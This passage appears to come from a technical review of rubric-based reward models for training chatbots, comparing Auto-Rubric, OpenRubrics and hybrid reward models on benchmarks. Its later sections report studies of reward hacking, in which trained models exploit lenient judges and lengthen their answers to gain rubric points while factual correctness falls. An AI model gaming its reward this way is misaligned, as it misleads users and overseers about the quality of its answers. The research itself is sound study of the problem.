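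Giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10 worked best. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, a chatbot trained this way scored 35.9%. Training on a judge's ratings without a rubric gave 23.9%, or 31.7% if the judge saw the reference answer. In a separate test, the full rubric gave 37.2%, the rubric without importance labels gave 38.8%, and the essential criteria alone gave 34.9%. The choice of criteria seems to have mattered more than their weights, though these differences are small. None of the baselines was a reward model trained on comparisons.

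### Drawing criteria from comparisons

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes Auto-Rubric, a method that derives its criteria from people's choices, whereas preference feedback supplied neither the features nor the weights in the bicarbonate rubric. In Auto-Rubric, a language model is given a prompt, two answers and the preferred one, and proposes criteria that would explain the choice. A judge then compares the two answers using these criteria. If the judge does not pick the preferred answer, the language model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, for up to ten rounds.

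After every ten pairs, the method compresses its collection. It turns each criterion into a vector that represents its meaning, then repeatedly adds the criterion that most increases the coding rate

C = ½ log det( I + EᵀE / (ε²n) )

where the columns of E are the vectors of the n criteria kept so far, and ε is 0.5. If the vectors have length 1, a single criterion gives a coding rate of ½ ln 5, or 0.80. Adding a paraphrase with the same vector leaves the rate at 0.80, but adding a criterion at right angles to the first raises it to ½ ln 9, or 1.10. The process stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which the researchers grouped under five headings.

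People's choices affect which criteria enter the collection, but the coding rate rewards only variety among the criteria. The check on each criterion is also lenient, because it uses the same pair the criterion came from. A judge guessing at random would pass within four attempts 94% of the time. Results on new pairs are better evidence. With Qwen3-32B as the judge, checking and revising raised accuracy by 2.4 points on RewardBench 2 and 2.0 on another benchmark, RM-Bench, compared with using the first proposal.

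In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) also ask a language model to contrast preferred and rejected answers, but they discard criteria that fail the check instead of revising them. They then train one model to write criteria for new prompts and another to judge answers by them. In this design, feedback can also change how the judge applies a criterion.

Inverse Constitutional AI, which Findeis and colleagues introduced in 2024, takes a set of choices and infers a "constitution", a short list of principles that would explain the choices. Xie and colleagues criticise it for often failing to verify the principles. For image generators, *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) comes closest to w · φ with features described in words. It weights proposed criteria by fitting a logistic regression to people's choices, with a penalty that removes most of the criteria.

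In all these methods, feedback can select only features that a language model can put into words and a judge can recognise. The criteria are also guesses about people's reasons, because nobody asks the annotators which features mattered to them, whereas Peng and colleagues did ask in their mushroom study. For example, if the polite reply is usually the longer one, "is polite" and "is thorough" may both pass the check.

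### Accuracy against ordinary reward models

The table shows Xie and colleagues' results for three judges, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Criteria given to the judge | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.84 | 82.47 | 86.33 |
| Inverse Constitutional AI | 84.45 | 83.54 | 87.75 |
| Auto-Rubric | 84.60 | 86.26 | 88.85 |

An ordinary reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, also built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs, averaged 81.98. Auto-Rubric scored higher, and Xie and colleagues conclude from this that a few criteria can capture most human preferences. But Qwen3-8B averaged 81.84 with no criteria, so the 70 pairs added only 2.8 points. Another ordinary reward model from the series, built on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 90.93, higher than every judge in the table.

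*Multi-Head ProbeRM* retested the same rubric and got much lower scores. On RewardBench 2, Qwen3-8B scored 57.8 with the Auto-Rubric criteria, compared with 80.9 in the original study. Its score without the criteria was also 22 points lower than in the original study, so most of the gap probably comes from how each team ran the judge. The original study, for example, took the majority of five votes. Across the new test's four benchmarks, the criteria lowered Qwen3-8B's average from 57.2 to 55.8. An older Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters averaged 64.7, and ArmoRM averaged 60.0.

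The 8-billion-parameter judge from OpenRubrics averaged 70.1 in its own study, compared with 61.7 for the best other judge of similar size. But in the new test it scored below the older Skywork model on all three benchmarks with results for both. Named criteria make a judgement easier to inspect, but there is no consistent evidence that they make it more accurate than an ordinary reward model's.

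### Adding measured features to a text encoder

The hybrid model in *Preference learning in shades of gray* combines a text encoder with four measured features: the answer's length, its toxicity, whether it is a refusal, and how similar its meaning is to the prompt's. The table shows how often the best version correctly ranked pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data.

| Input | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
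| Text only | 72 |
| Text and refusal | 74 |
| Text and length | 75 |
| Text and similarity | 77 |
| Text and toxicity | 78 |
| Text and all four | 83 |

All ten encoders in the study improved by 7 to 11 points. They had apparently not learned from feedback to make full use of these properties, even though the text contains everything needed to compute them. Only the toxicity score adds outside knowledge, because it comes from a separately trained classifier.

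The gains are surprisingly large for such simple features. Preferred answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, which seems too small a difference for length to add three points. The model's interaction terms may let length count for more in some kinds of answer than in others, but the result still needs replication.

### When the judge misreads a criterion

Naming a criterion doesn't guarantee that the reward depends on it, because the judge may not apply the words as their author intended. The fourth criterion in the bicarbonate rubric requires both the calculation and the adjusted dose. If the judge accepts the calculation alone, answer A gains 3 points, raising its score from 0.35 to 0.48. Answer A then beats answer B, which scored 0.43, even though A recommends five times the dose in the reference answer.

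Training can make such errors more common. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on rubric scores from either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, three leading models checked the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit. With the weak judge, the share that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% for medical questions and from 63% to 75% for scientific ones. In 36% of the errors, the judge credited a compound criterion when the answer met only part of it, as in the bicarbonate example. The judges also gave credit when an answer only implied a claim, or when it covered a related topic instead of making the specific claim.

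The natural fix is a better judge. With the stronger judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The chatbot's HealthBench score also reached about 0.32, whereas with the weak judge it peaked at 0.29 and then fell. Explicit criteria also help because researchers can check each decision separately, which they can't do with an ordinary reward model's single score.

But testing a judge before training may not show how badly it will fail. On a 100-point measure of agreement with medical experts, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2. The three checking models together scored 80.5, so they can also be wrong.

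### Why rubrics lengthen answers

A judge that applies every criterion correctly still can't penalise a fault the rubric leaves out. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. The bicarbonate rubric has the same imbalance. Even its pitfall criterion penalises an omission. An extra sentence can therefore earn points, but no criterion penalises padding or a false claim about another subject.

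With the stronger judge, the average answer to a medical question grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained chatbot's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without it preferred the original chatbot's on 78.4%. On a 7-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. Judges without the rubric were told to score a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one, which may have widened the disagreement. Mahmoud and colleagues call the link between these rubrics and longer answers correlational.

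*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that length isn't the underlying problem, because making answers 42% shorter did not make them more appropriate to the question. Changing the weights didn't help either, leaving appropriateness at 25.3, compared with 54.1 before training. Grouping related criteria into protocols for the judge to apply as a whole did help, which suggests that the problem is adding up separate criteria.

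Another remedy is to reward precision as well as coverage. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) does this by predicting which parts of an answer are necessary. Ordinary rubric training lowered the share of criteria about what to avoid that answers met by 3.2 percentage points, whereas this method raised it by 5.7, with nearly the same gain on criteria that reward inclusion. A plain length penalty would be riskier because it could replace one bias with another, a problem that Lamparth and colleagues also analyze for rubric scores.

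Developers can also add missing criteria while the chatbot is training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) repeatedly compares pairs of answers to find errors and desirable properties that the rubric doesn't cover, then adds criteria for them. This improved results by up to 8 percentage points over training on fixed, human-written rubrics.
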